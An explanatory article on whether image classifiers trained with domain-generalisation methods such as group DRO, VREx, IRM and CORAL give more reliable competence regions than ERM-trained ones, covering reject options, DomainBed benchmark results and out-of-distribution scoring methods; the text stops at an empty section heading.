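# Do classifiers trained for robustness to domain shift have more reliable competence regions than classifiers trained by empirical risk minimisation?

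## What a competence region is and what would make one more reliable

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Its competence region is the set of inputs on which a user accepts its answers, because a score computed for each input indicates that the input is familiar or the answer is likely to be right. Inputs outside the region go to a human or get no answer. Competence regions matter most when the data in use differ from the training data, because accuracy measured on the training sources is then no longer a good guide to accuracy in use. Researchers have designed many training methods to keep classifiers accurate despite such differences. Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023) asked whether these methods also give better competence regions than ordinary training in *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*.

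One of their examples uses PACS, a standard collection of images in four styles. They trained a classifier on photos, art and sketches, then applied it to cartoons. A cartoon elephant still has a trunk, but its colours, outlines and proportions may be unlike those of any elephant in the training set. Each style is a domain, meaning a source of data with its own distribution, and moving from the training domains to another is a domain shift. Data from the training domains are in-distribution (ID), and data from the domain left out of training are out-of-distribution (OOD). The problem is common outside benchmarks. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes medical systems that work in the hospital that supplied the data but fail in others, and self-driving cars that struggle in unfamiliar light or weather.

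Domain generalisation is the task of training on several domains to predict well on a domain absent from training. Developers have no data from the new domain, not even unlabelled images, so they must assume that something stays the same across domains. Müller's doctoral thesis, *Robustness and Domain Generalization*, gives the example of cats in cartoons, paintings and photographs. The shape of the cat persists across styles and should help in a new style, unlike the brushwork.

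Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training. A developer would like to minimise the expected loss on future inputs, but nobody can compute that without the future inputs, so ERM minimises the average loss on the training examples:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the classifier, xᵢ and yᵢ are the i-th input and its correct label, and ℓ is the penalty for the prediction. ERM pools the training domains and treats none of them specially. A known weakness is that many different classifiers can reach nearly the same training loss. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) notes that such classifiers can still differ a great deal on unseen domains, and we can't use the training loss to choose between them.

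A robust training method changes the objective, the data or the updates to favour classifiers that generalise to new domains. Some methods encourage similar internal features across domains, while others simulate domain shift during training, increase the variety of the training images or penalise solutions that perform badly on one domain. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) sorts the field into roughly these families. Each method assumes something about what stays constant across domains, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress that it is not clear in advance which assumption is correct.

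### Where the option to reject comes from

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer is much older than domain generalisation. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) studied machines that read printed characters blurred by wear and noise. The design had one channel for each character and an extra channel for rejection, and one of its criteria was to minimise the error rate for a given rejection rate. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection.

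*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states the rule in modern terms: give the best available answer unless its expected loss exceeds the loss from rejecting. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of 0.2, the classifier should reject whenever its best answer has less than an 80% chance of being right. However, applying the rule requires knowing the true probabilities.

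El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name "selective classification" for the whole subject and described a selective classifier by its coverage (the share of inputs it answers) and its risk (the average loss on those inputs). Their example of a useful system takes an error limit, say 2%, and answers as many inputs as it can within that limit.

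*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to reject an input, ambiguity and novelty. An ambiguous input lies where the classifier cannot recover the right label, perhaps because two classes overlap there. A novel input is unlike anything in the training set. Domain shift can produce both. A crude cartoon may look halfway between a dog and a horse, or it may resemble none of the training images. The distinction matters when choosing a score, because a classifier's predicted probabilities mostly reflect ambiguity, and the classifier can assign a high probability to a label even when the image is novel.

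### The score, the region and the coverage

Müller and colleagues build a competence region from an incompetence score s(x), a number that should be higher where the classifier is more likely to be wrong. One such score is the distance from an input to its nearest neighbour among the training images, measured in the classifier's internal features. Another is the negative of the highest class probability. Given a threshold α, the competence region is the set

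{x : s(x) ≤ α}

and the coverage on a domain is the number of its inputs that fall inside this set, divided by the number of all its inputs. Raising α enlarges the region. Once α is high enough to admit everything, accuracy in the region equals full-coverage accuracy, which is the ordinary accuracy with no rejection.

A score is useful only if the classifier's errors tend to receive high scores. Müller and colleagues formalise this by calling a score admissible if accuracy inside the region falls steadily as α rises, for any mild shift in the inputs. In their cartoon illustration, the ERM classifier correctly labelled all nine of the displayed images with the lowest scores, but only two of the nine with the highest. These eighteen images illustrate how the score should behave, but they are too few to prove much.

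The score also depends on the classifier. Different training methods produce different internal features and class probabilities, so the same cartoon can fall inside one classifier's region and outside the other's. Comparing training methods therefore always means comparing classifier and score together, even when the formula for the score stays the same.

### Why the threshold comes from the training domains

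In domain generalisation, the cartoons arrive only after the classifier is finished, so we can't use labelled cartoons to choose α. If we could, the choice would be easy, because we could sort them by score and grow the region until accuracy fell to the desired level. More generally, as Franc and colleagues point out, finding the threshold that meets a target risk requires the joint distribution of inputs and labels, which nobody has for the new domain.

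The developer does have held-out data from the training domains. The usual method is to compute scores on those data and pick a threshold from them, for instance the one that accepts 95% of the data, as Müller and colleagues do in their main comparison. This fixes the coverage on photos, art and sketches, but the coverage on cartoons could still be 90% or 30%, and the threshold doesn't fix the accuracy on the accepted cartoons either.

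More careful work on the training domains cannot remove the difficulty either. *Rural Readiness* (2026) considers all the classifiers whose error stays below a set limit on every training domain. Without some assumption about how the training domains relate to the new one, the training data support no better guarantee than the error of the worst of these classifiers on the new domain. This argument about choosing a classifier seems to apply to choosing a threshold too. A threshold that holds the error to 5% on photos, art and sketches may also do so on cartoons if the shift is mild, but the training data cannot confirm that it is.

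### Why accuracy and coverage compete

A classifier can almost always raise its accuracy by rejecting more inputs. It makes no errors if it rejects everything, but is then useless, and its accuracy drops to the full-coverage figure if it accepts everything. Hendrickx and colleagues recommend judging a classifier across the whole range in between, with a curve that plots accuracy on the accepted inputs against the share rejected.

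Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use as a reference the best curve of accuracy against coverage that a given full-coverage accuracy allows. Suppose a classifier is right on 84% of all inputs. A perfect score would rank every correct answer ahead of every error, so accuracy would stay at 100% until coverage reached 84%. Beyond that, the region has to include errors, and accuracy becomes 0.84 divided by the coverage, or about 93% at 90% coverage and 84% at full coverage. Real classifiers fall below this curve, partly because some errors have low scores.

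Müller and colleagues summarise each region by its coverage and two differences in accuracy. OOD-Gain is accuracy on the accepted OOD inputs minus accuracy on all OOD inputs, so it measures how much rejection improves accuracy. ID-Gain is accuracy on the accepted OOD inputs minus accuracy on all ID inputs. If ID-Gain is zero or more, the classifier is at least as accurate on the accepted OOD inputs as it is on ID inputs.

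### Two meanings of "more reliable"

One training method can give a more reliable competence region than another in two senses. Accuracy in the region can be higher when both classifiers use the same acceptance rule, such as a threshold that keeps 95% of the ID data. Or the region can cover more of the new domain at the same accuracy. A hospital worried about wrong diagnoses will care about the first, and one short of radiologists may care more about the second.

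Franc and colleagues formalise the problems of minimising risk subject to a minimum coverage and maximising coverage subject to a maximum risk. They prove that using the best classifier and accepting inputs in increasing order of expected loss, up to some cut-off, solves both. The two aims therefore don't conflict in the ideal case, but in practice one trained classifier may be better at small coverage and another at large coverage.

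The first formal problem also differs from what experimenters can do under domain shift. Franc and colleagues require a minimum coverage, whereas a threshold set on the training domains fixes only the acceptance rule, so coverage can change on the new domain. A classifier can then be more accurate on the inputs it accepts merely because its score rejects more inputs. If it accepted 100 of 1,000 inputs and got 99 right, its region would be 99% accurate but nearly useless, because it would exclude 90% of the inputs.

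An invented example shows how the measures can disagree. Models A and B each have 95% ID accuracy, and both receive the same 1,000 inputs from a new domain and use the same acceptance rule.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on all 1,000 inputs | 840 (84%) | 860 (86%) |
| Accepted inputs | 660 (66%) | 800 (80%) |
| Right among the accepted | 627 (95%) | 760 (95%) |
| Wrong among the accepted | 33 | 40 |
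| Wrong among the rejected | 127 of 340 | 100 of 200 |
| OOD-Gain | 11 points | 9 points |
| ID-Gain | 0 points | 0 points |

The models tie by the first meaning, since both are right on 95% of the inputs they accept. B is clearly better by the second meaning, because it gives 133 more correct answers and leaves 140 fewer inputs for a human. But B has the smaller OOD-Gain, so ranking the models by OOD-Gain alone would wrongly favour A. OOD-Gain is measured from full-coverage accuracy, and B starts two points higher, so it has less to gain. Even with perfect rejection, A could gain at most 16 points and B at most 14.

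Suppose that B's score is admissible, meaning that accuracy does not fall when the threshold becomes stricter. Tightening B's threshold until it accepted only 660 inputs would then keep its accuracy at 95% or above, at least as good as A's at the same coverage. Without that assumption, B's accuracy could fall to just under 94%, because the 140 extra rejections could all be correct answers, leaving 620 right out of 660.

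ID-Gain has a similar weakness. A model with 90% ID accuracy that is right on 93% of the inputs it accepts has an ID-Gain of +3 percentage points. A model with 95% ID accuracy that is right on 94% of the inputs it accepts has an ID-Gain of −1, even though its region is more accurate. This could easily mislead in a comparison of training methods, because a method may lose some accuracy on the training domains while gaining robustness. It is safest to judge a region by its accuracy and coverage together, and to treat the two gains as supplements.

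There are reasons to expect robust training to help on both counts. If it leads a classifier to rely on features that persist across domains, the classifier should make fewer errors on cartoons, and Müller and colleagues suggest that successful invariant features ought to produce a more valuable competence region. Rabanser and Papernot list distribution shift as a separate source of loss in selective classification, and hold that it calls for distributionally robust training. But a training method could reduce errors overall without improving the ordering of those that remain, and it could also fail to reduce errors.

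## Robust methods against ERM when every input is accepted

A robust training method could improve a competence region simply by making fewer errors overall. The easiest test is to accept every input and compare accuracies. Researchers have done this many times since 2020, and ERM has performed surprisingly well.

### How the robust methods change training

Write Rₑ(f) for the average loss of classifier f on training domain e, and suppose there are m training domains of equal size. The average loss that ERM minimises is then the plain average of the domain losses:

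(1/m) Σₑ Rₑ(f)

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest of them instead:

maxₑ Rₑ(f)

In practice, group DRO gives more weight during training to the domains with larger errors. VREx, short for variance risk extrapolation, keeps the average and adds a penalty on the variance of the domain losses:

(1/m) Σₑ Rₑ(f) + β Var(R₁(f), …, Rₘ(f))

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. VREx penalises variation in the loss between training domains because the loss may vary even more in a new domain. An invented example with three classifiers shows how the objectives differ.

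| Classifier | Loss on photos | Loss on art | Loss on sketches | Average | Largest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.047 |
| Q | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0 |
| R | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.4 | 0.002 |

ERM selects P, which is poor on sketches but has the lowest average risk. Under group DRO, Q and R tie, and both beat P. VREx selects R when the penalty weight β is 10 but Q when it is 20, even though R is at least as good as Q on every domain. A strong variance penalty can therefore favour a classifier that is equally mediocre on every domain.

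Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) works on the classifier's internal features. It looks for features φ such that the same final layer is optimal in every training domain. Checking this exactly is too expensive, so the usual version multiplies the classifier's outputs by a number w, fixed at 1, and penalises any domain whose loss would fall if w changed:

(1/m) Σₑ [ Rₑ(φ) + λ ‖∇w Rₑ(w·φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

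Here φ is the whole network up to its outputs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For example, if the outputs are overconfident on sketches and underconfident on photos, no single w suits both and the penalty is positive.

CORAL (correlation alignment) makes the features themselves look alike across domains. If μₑ is the mean of the features on domain e and Cₑ is their covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together, CORAL minimises

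(1/m) Σₑ Rₑ(f) + λ Σ ( ‖μₑ − μₑ′‖² + ‖Cₑ − Cₑ′‖² )

where the second sum runs over all pairs of training domains e and e′. The penalty ignores the labels, so it also pushes features together when the domains differ only because one contains more dogs.

Four other methods come up often:

- Fish favours updates that reduce the loss on several domains at once. It takes a small step on each domain in turn, then moves the original weights part of the way towards the result.
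- Spectral decoupling (SD) penalises large raw outputs. Without the penalty, a network that is already very confident because of one easy feature has little reason to learn others.
- SagNet (style-agnostic network) mixes the style statistics of different images during training, so that colour and texture say less about the class and shape says more.
- Mixup trains on weighted averages of two images from different domains, with their labels averaged in the same proportion.

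These methods all assume that what is stable across the training domains will stay stable in a new one, though they rely on this assumption in different ways. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* identifies it as the premise of methods that align features across domains. The training data cannot confirm it. If photos, paintings and sketches all showed elephants on grass, grass would look like a stable sign of an elephant, and comparing those domains would not reveal that elephants appear in living rooms in cartoons. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) point out in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* that minimising the worst loss over all possible domains is impossible without some restriction on how domains may differ.

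### DomainBed

By 2020 there were dozens of robust methods, but their papers used different datasets, networks and tuning, so the reported gains were hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test called DomainBed. Its first version covered ERM and eight robust methods on seven datasets. The last column below gives ERM's accuracy on unseen domains when the network was chosen using only data from the training domains.

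| Dataset | Content | What changes between domains | ERM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | Handwritten digits | Angle of rotation | 98.0% |
| PACS | Animals, people and objects in seven classes | Photo, art, cartoon or sketch | 85.7% |
| VLCS | Photographs of common objects | Source collection | 77.4% |
| Office-Home | Household and office objects | Art, clip art, product picture or photo | 67.5% |
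| Colored MNIST | Digits in two classes | Link between colour and class | 52.0% |
| Terra Incognita | Wild animals | Location of the camera | 47.2% |
| DomainNet | Objects in 345 classes | Six visual styles | 41.2% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all domains but one, measured accuracy on the one left out, and repeated this for every domain. For each method and left-out domain, they tried 20 random combinations of hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as β or the learning rate). They ran the study three times with fresh random choices to check that no method won by luck. In total they trained 45,900 networks.

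After training 20 networks, a developer must choose one. This is the problem of model selection, and it resembles the problem of setting the threshold α, because labelled data from the new domain are missing in both cases. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method without a selection rule is incomplete, and they compared three rules:

- Training-domain validation sets aside part of each training domain, pools these parts, and picks the network with the highest accuracy on them. It assumes that the new domain resembles the training domains.
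- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation hides each training domain in turn, averages the accuracy on the hidden ones, picks the best hyperparameters, and retrains on all the training domains. It assumes that the new domain differs from the training domains much as they differ from one another.
- Oracle selection picks the network that does best on held-out data from the new domain itself. Developers can't do this in practice, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not regard it as a valid benchmark, but it gives a rough idea of how much better selection could help.

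No method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one percentage point under any of the three model-selection rules. With training-domain validation, CORAL came first at 67.2%, ERM scored 67.0%, and group DRO came last at 65.5%. ERM also beat the best earlier published results on the four datasets for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz highlighted the comparison. On PACS, for example, ERM scored 85.7%, and the best earlier result was 84.5%. They suspected that ERM did better than earlier results because of the larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning.

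The model selection rule affected accuracy more than the training method did. ERM's average accuracy was 63.8% with leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, 67.0% with training-domain validation and 68.9% with oracle selection. Most of the difference between the first two averages comes from Colored MNIST, where ERM scored 34.2% with leave-one-domain-out cross-validation and 52.0% with training-domain validation.

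Later papers often drop the two datasets of digits and average over the other five. Eastwood and colleagues give the figures below, all with training-domain validation. The last column also leaves out DomainNet. MLDG repeatedly treats some training domains as if they were new.

| Method | Average over five datasets | Average without DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 61.6% | 68.5% |
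| Group DRO | 60.9% | 67.6% |
| VREx | 61.9% | 69.0% |
| Mixup | 63.4% | 69.5% |
| MLDG | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| CORAL | 64.6% | 70.3% |

IRM, group DRO and VREx average clearly below ERM in the first column, and much of the gap comes from DomainNet, where each scored about 34% and ERM scored 41%. Without DomainNet, VREx matches ERM and IRM nearly does. The ranking therefore depends quite heavily on which datasets are averaged. Only CORAL beats ERM by more than a percentage point in both columns.

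*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, by Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, examines why the penalties don't help more by splitting the error on new domains into four parts. The first is error on the training domains themselves. The second is the extra error that remains even after fitting a new final layer to labelled data from the new domains, because the features don't separate the classes there. The third is the further error from requiring one final layer to serve both old and new domains. The fourth is the error added by fitting the final layer to the training domains alone.

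The largest part varied with the method, the dataset and even the length of training, so no single change would fix them all. On Colored MNIST, most methods made the features alike across the training domains but not in the new one, so their shared assumption failed. On Camelyon-17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, making the features more alike across all domains left them less useful in the new ones, apparently by discarding relevant information.

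### How the comparison stands in 2025 and 2026

CORAL lost its lead when Chen and Seghouane (2026) retrained ERM and twelve other existing methods under a common protocol in *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization*. They used ResNet-50, the standard image network also used in DomainBed. Averaged over four datasets, ERM scored 68.7%, SagNet 67.2% and CORAL 66.9%. On PACS, ERM scored 84.1%, CORAL 82.9% and SagNet 82.7%. On VLCS, CORAL scored 75.6%, ERM 74.5% and SagNet 73.8%.

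Both robust methods were ahead of ERM in the older results for the same four datasets. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) lists 70.3% for CORAL, 70.2% for SagNet and 68.9% for ERM. Chen and Seghouane followed one published set of training settings, and CORAL may do better with settings chosen by a separate search. Even so, a lead of just over one point that becomes a deficit of nearly two is weak evidence for either method.

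The pattern also appears in phone sensor data. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compared training objectives for recognising people's activities from this data. No objective was significantly better than ERM overall, and several were significantly worse in one of the two main test settings. The strongest alternative, ERM++, is ERM with extra tuning. In that setting, it averaged 0.8 points more than plain ERM but beat it in only 52.9% of runs across the hyperparameters tried.

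Pretraining now matters far more than the choice between these objectives. Almost all image classifiers start from a network pretrained on a much larger dataset. Chen and Seghouane's method beat ERM by 0.8 points with ResNet-50, but replacing ResNet-50 with a large recent network raised its average from 69.5% to 76.6%.

In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) froze the features of a large version of CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions from the web, and trained only a linear final layer on PACS by ERM. The resulting classifier reached 98.6% accuracy on unseen styles, equal to the best specialised method they cite. A score this high leaves little room for improvement, so PACS is of little use for comparing training methods that start from features like these.

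Zhu and colleagues also explain why ERM is so hard to beat on such benchmarks. A dog is a dog in both a photo and a sketch, so one classifier can be right in every domain, and pooling the data loses nothing in principle. This no longer holds when the correct answer to the same input depends on the domain. Robust training helps little in that case, because it relies on what the domains have in common. In one of their datasets, each domain is a person who rated the sentiment of sentences, and people often disagreed about the same sentence. Pooled ERM scored 49.1% there, and group DRO, CORAL and IRM did no better, with 48.1% to 49.1%. A classifier that also received details such as the rater's age reached 90.5%. On Amazon reviews, where reviewers use the star scale differently, ERM scored 72.0%, CORAL 71.1%, IRM 70.3% and group DRO 70.0%.

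Training methods can still differ widely in accuracy when they start from the same strong pretrained model. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) started every method from a CLIP model and averaged accuracy over the five usual datasets. ERM scored 65.5% and CORAL 65.0%, but the best method, CLIPood, scored 78.1%. CLIPood keeps the network close to its pretrained state and averages the old weights with the new ones. ERM could change the whole network, which probably damaged features that were already good. On PACS, ERM reached 85.2%, far below the 98.6% that Zhu and colleagues got by freezing a larger CLIP model. Researchers who compare a method with ERM therefore need to state how much of the network ERM could change.

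The test domains may also not be new to the pretrained model. Teterwak and colleagues found evidence that images from these domains occur in the pretraining data. They split the test images by how closely the pretrained model associated each one with the text of its correct label. On closely matched images, CLIPood scored 84.7% and ERM 71.1%. On poorly matched images, the best combination of methods scored 57.2% and ERM 47.0%. The closeness of the match predicts errors well, but it could not serve as an incompetence score after deployment because computing it requires the correct label.

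### The best case for robust methods

Some recent methods have sizeable reported gains over ERM without a stronger pretrained network. RC-Align, from Yeom and colleagues, makes the features of each class more similar across domains and includes practice on held-out training domains. It averaged 73.0% on four datasets, compared with 68.9% for ERM. However, their ERM scores are identical to the older ones in Eastwood and colleagues' table, so they seem to have compared a new method with an old ERM run. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) reports a rise from 67.6% to 73.5% for a method that also makes the features of same-class images more similar. The method's lead over ERM grew to 16.3 points when only 5% of the training data had labels, which suggests that robust methods may be most useful when labels are scarce.

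Averages can also understate a benefit in the worst domains. Eastwood and colleagues proposed EQRM, which minimises a chosen quantile of the domain losses, such as the loss that a classifier would stay below in 90% of domains. They tested it on iWildCam, where the task is to identify animals and each domain is one camera. Over 48 new cameras, the average loss was 0.98 for EQRM and 1.31 for ERM. At the 90th percentile of cameras, the loss was 1.81 for EQRM and 2.73 for ERM. Group DRO, which is supposed to protect against bad domains, did worse than ERM on both measures, with an average loss of 1.73 and a 90th-percentile loss of 3.36. A benchmark with four domains could not have shown the differences at the 90th percentile, because four domains are too few to estimate it reliably.

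Robust methods gain most on data built around a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in training but fails elsewhere. The standard example is Colored MNIST, from the paper that introduced IRM. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Shape gives the right class 75% of the time, because the dataset's designers flipped a quarter of the labels. Colour gives the right class 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, so a classifier does better in training by following colour than by following shape. In the test domain, however, colour gives the right class only 10% of the time.

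Eastwood and colleagues trained several methods on this version, with a period of ERM before the penalties took effect. ERM reached 27.9% accuracy on the test domain and group DRO 29.0%, while IRM reached 69.7%, SD 70.3% and VREx 71.6%. ERM trained on grey digits, which have no colour to exploit, reached 72.1%. Group DRO fails here because colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training domains, so minimising the worse of the two losses still favours colour. VREx penalises the difference between the two losses, and relying on colour creates such a difference because colour is more predictive in one domain than in the other. Without the initial period of ERM, VREx reached only 55.2%.

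A developer may not be able to achieve this gain. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, ran ERM and thirteen robust methods with training-domain validation, and every one scored between 9.8% and 10.5% on the domain with the reversed colours. Model selection explains the result. On validation data from the two training domains, a network that follows colour is right about 85% of the time and one that follows shape can't exceed 75%, so validation favours the colour network, although the shape network would do better on the reversed domain. In DomainBed, IRM averaged 70.2% over the three Colored MNIST domains and ERM 58.5% with oracle selection, but both scored about 52% with training-domain validation.

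Li and colleagues avoided this problem using only the training domains. They matched each validation image with one of similar colour but the opposite class, so that colour no longer predicted the class. Selecting networks on these balanced data raised accuracy on the reversed domain to 30.7% for ERM, 40.1% for IRM and 49.9% for VREx. When they balanced the training data in the same way, ERM reached 69.7%, slightly ahead of IRM and VREx. The choice of objective therefore matters much less once the misleading link between colour and class is removed from the training data.

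Larger pretrained networks don't solve this problem. Li and colleagues trained a linear final layer on EVA, a pretrained network with a billion parameters, and got 98.7% accuracy on PACS but only 51.3% on Colored MNIST. A network can learn what a sketch of a dog looks like during pretraining, which helps on PACS, but it can't learn there that colour will stop predicting the label in Colored MNIST.

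### What full-coverage accuracy leaves open

Two classifiers can have the same accuracy at full coverage, the end point of the accuracy-coverage curve, and differ everywhere else on the curve. Suppose each makes 160 errors on 1,000 inputs and rejects 200 of the inputs. If the first classifier rejects 120 of the inputs it gets wrong, it is right on 760 of the 800 it accepts, or 95%. If the second rejects only 40 of the inputs it gets wrong, it is right on 680, or 85%.

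Accuracy at full coverage limits the rest of the curve. If a classifier has accuracy a on all inputs, then at coverage c the perfect score described earlier gives an accuracy of a/c, capped at 100%. The worst possible score, which rejects only correct answers, gives (a − (1 − c))/c. For a classifier with 84% accuracy, the range is 83% to 88% at 95% coverage, but 73% to 100% at 60% coverage. On datasets like PACS, the gaps between ERM and most robust methods are one or two points, much smaller than the 27-point range at 60% coverage. A method that ties with ERM at full coverage could therefore easily have a much better or much worse competence region.

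There are reasons to expect the curves to differ. SD limits the size of the outputs and Mixup trains on blended labels, so both can change the class probabilities that many incompetence scores use, even when the predicted class stays the same. CORAL pulls the features of different domains together, which might help by bringing a cartoon closer to photos of the same animal. But it might also bring an unfamiliar cartoon close to the training images while the classifier still gets it wrong, so a score based on that distance would miss the error.

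Large gaps in accuracy at full coverage matter because low accuracy limits how much of the test domain any score can include in a reliable region. On Colored MNIST, Eastwood and colleagues measured 27.9% accuracy for ERM. At that accuracy, even a perfect score could cover at most 29% of the test domain with a region that is 95% accurate. With VREx's accuracy of 71.6%, the limit is 75%.

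## The Heidelberg experiment: building competence regions on 32 unseen domains

Researchers have to measure the reliability of competence regions directly because they can't infer it from accuracy at full coverage alone. Müller and colleagues, based mainly at Heidelberg University, trained networks by several methods, built competence regions from nine scores, and recorded accuracy and coverage on domains absent from training.

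All six datasets come from the DomainBed repository, and all but SVIRO were in its first version. SVIRO contains synthetic images of the back seats of ten car models, and each model is a domain. Leaving out one domain at a time gave 32 test domains: four each from PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita, six from DomainNet and ten from SVIRO.

The experiment used nine classifiers for each of the 32 test domains. Six were trained with robust methods (Fish, group DRO, SD, SagNet, Mixup and VREx), and three were trained with ERM on different networks (a ResNet, a Vision Transformer and a Swin Transformer). Applying nine scores to each of the 288 resulting classifiers gave 2,592 combinations.

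They split the data from the training domains into three parts. They used the first to train the network and fit any scores that needed fitting, the second, the validation set, to choose hyperparameters and the threshold, and the third to measure ID accuracy. They used data from the left-out domain only at the end, so it could not influence the region.

The 2,592 combinations are far from independent, because they share 32 test domains, ten of which come from SVIRO. Müller similarly points out in his thesis that each new domain gives only one noisy signal of how well a method copes with domain shift, however many images the domain contains.

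### The nine scores

All nine scores are post-hoc, meaning they are computed from a trained network without changing it. An image classifier turns an image into features, a long list of numbers in the second-to-last layer. The final layer turns the features into one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The scores differ mainly in which of these quantities they use.

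Deep-KNN uses the features. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, compute it as follows:

1. Run every training image through the network and store its features, scaled so that each list of features has length 1.
2. Compute and scale the features of the new image in the same way.
3. Measure the distance from the new image's features to each stored list.
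4. Take the k-th smallest distance as the score.

Müller and colleagues set k to 1, so their score is the distance to the nearest training image. Suppose a network had only two features, and a cartoon had the values (3, 4), which scale to (0.6, 0.8). If the stored training images lie at (0.8, 0.6), (0, 1) and (1, 0), the distances are about 0.28, 0.63 and 0.89, and the score is 0.28. With a threshold of 0.30, the cartoon would be inside the competence region.

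The score does not depend on the class of the nearest training image. A cartoon dog whose features lie close to those of photographed horses gets a low score, even though the classifier will probably call it a horse. With k set to 1, a single odd training image can also make a new image look familiar. Sun and colleagues used larger values, 50 for a dataset with ten classes and 200 for one with a hundred.

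The maximum softmax score uses the probabilities. If the logits are z₁, …, z_K, the probability of class k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

and the score is the negative of the largest probability. An image with logits of 5 for dog, 3 for horse and 1 for elephant gets probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so its score is −0.87. A threshold of −0.80 would accept it.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* and showed why it can work even though the probabilities are misleading. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their classifier gave its wrong answers an average probability of 80%. Yet a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time. A competence region only needs the score to rank correct answers above wrong ones,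 because the threshold can correct for probabilities that are all too high. This ranking can also fail. Their digit classifier gave images of random noise an average probability of 91%.

Softmax also discards the overall size of the logits. Logits of 2, 0 and −2 give exactly the same probabilities as 5, 3 and 1, because only the differences matter. The energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps this information:

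E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The energy is about −5.1 for the first set of logits and −2.1 for the second, so the second image counts as less familiar. In one real example, an image from the training distribution and an image of a house number both had a highest probability of at least 0.99, but their energies were −11.2 and −7.1.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed an even simpler score, the maximum logit, in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. They noticed that when a dataset has many similar classes, softmax spreads the probability over several of them, so a familiar image can receive low confidence. *ReAct* (2021) caps unusually large features before the final layer, and Müller and colleagues combined it with the energy score.

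Of the remaining scores, ViM is the most important for the results. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, find the main directions in which the training features vary and measure how much of a new image's features lies outside them. If r is this leftover part, ViM orders images in the same way as

c‖r‖ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where c is a constant that puts the two terms on a similar scale. The second term is the energy score. Müller and colleagues class ViM as feature-based, but it really uses both features and logits.

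| Score | Group | An input gets a high score when |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-KNN | Feature | it is far from the nearest training image |
| ViM | Feature | its features leave the main training directions and its logits are small |
| Mahalanobis | Density | it is far from the centre of every class, allowing for how the features vary |
| GMM | Density | a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the training features gives it a low density |
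| PCA | Reconstruction | the main training directions reproduce its features badly |
| Softmax | Logit | its highest class probability is low |
| Logit | Logit | its largest logit is small |
| Energy | Logit | its logits are small when combined |
| Energy-React | Logit | the same holds after large features have been capped |

The Mahalanobis score comes from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). Energy scores are still used, and *TriScore* (2026) computes one after subtracting each class's average logit.

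Researchers designed most of these scores for OOD detection, where the test images usually belong to none of the classifier's classes, so a good score rejects all of them. Sun and colleagues, for example, trained a network on CIFAR-10 and set thresholds that kept 95% of ID images. Deep-KNN then wrongly accepted 29% of the images from other datasets, and softmax accepted 58%. In domain generalisation, however, a cartoon elephant is OOD but still an elephant, and the score should accept it if the classifier gets it right. A score that is excellent at detecting cartoons could therefore still be poor at identifying which ones the classifier misclassifies.

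### The 95% threshold

The scores have different units, so Müller and colleagues could not use one threshold for all of them. Instead, for each network and score, they chose the threshold α₉₅ that accepted 95% of the ID validation images. With 1,000 validation images, that is the 950th lowest score. Müller notes that coverage on the ID test set stays very close to coverage on the validation set, as one would expect when both come from the same domains.

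This choice needs no labels. It rejects about 5% of ID inputs whether the classifier is wrong on 1% of them or 20%, so it does not guarantee any particular accuracy. Sun and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use the same 95% convention. Müller and colleagues also tried nearby percentiles and found that the comparison between scores changed little.

### What the theory grants

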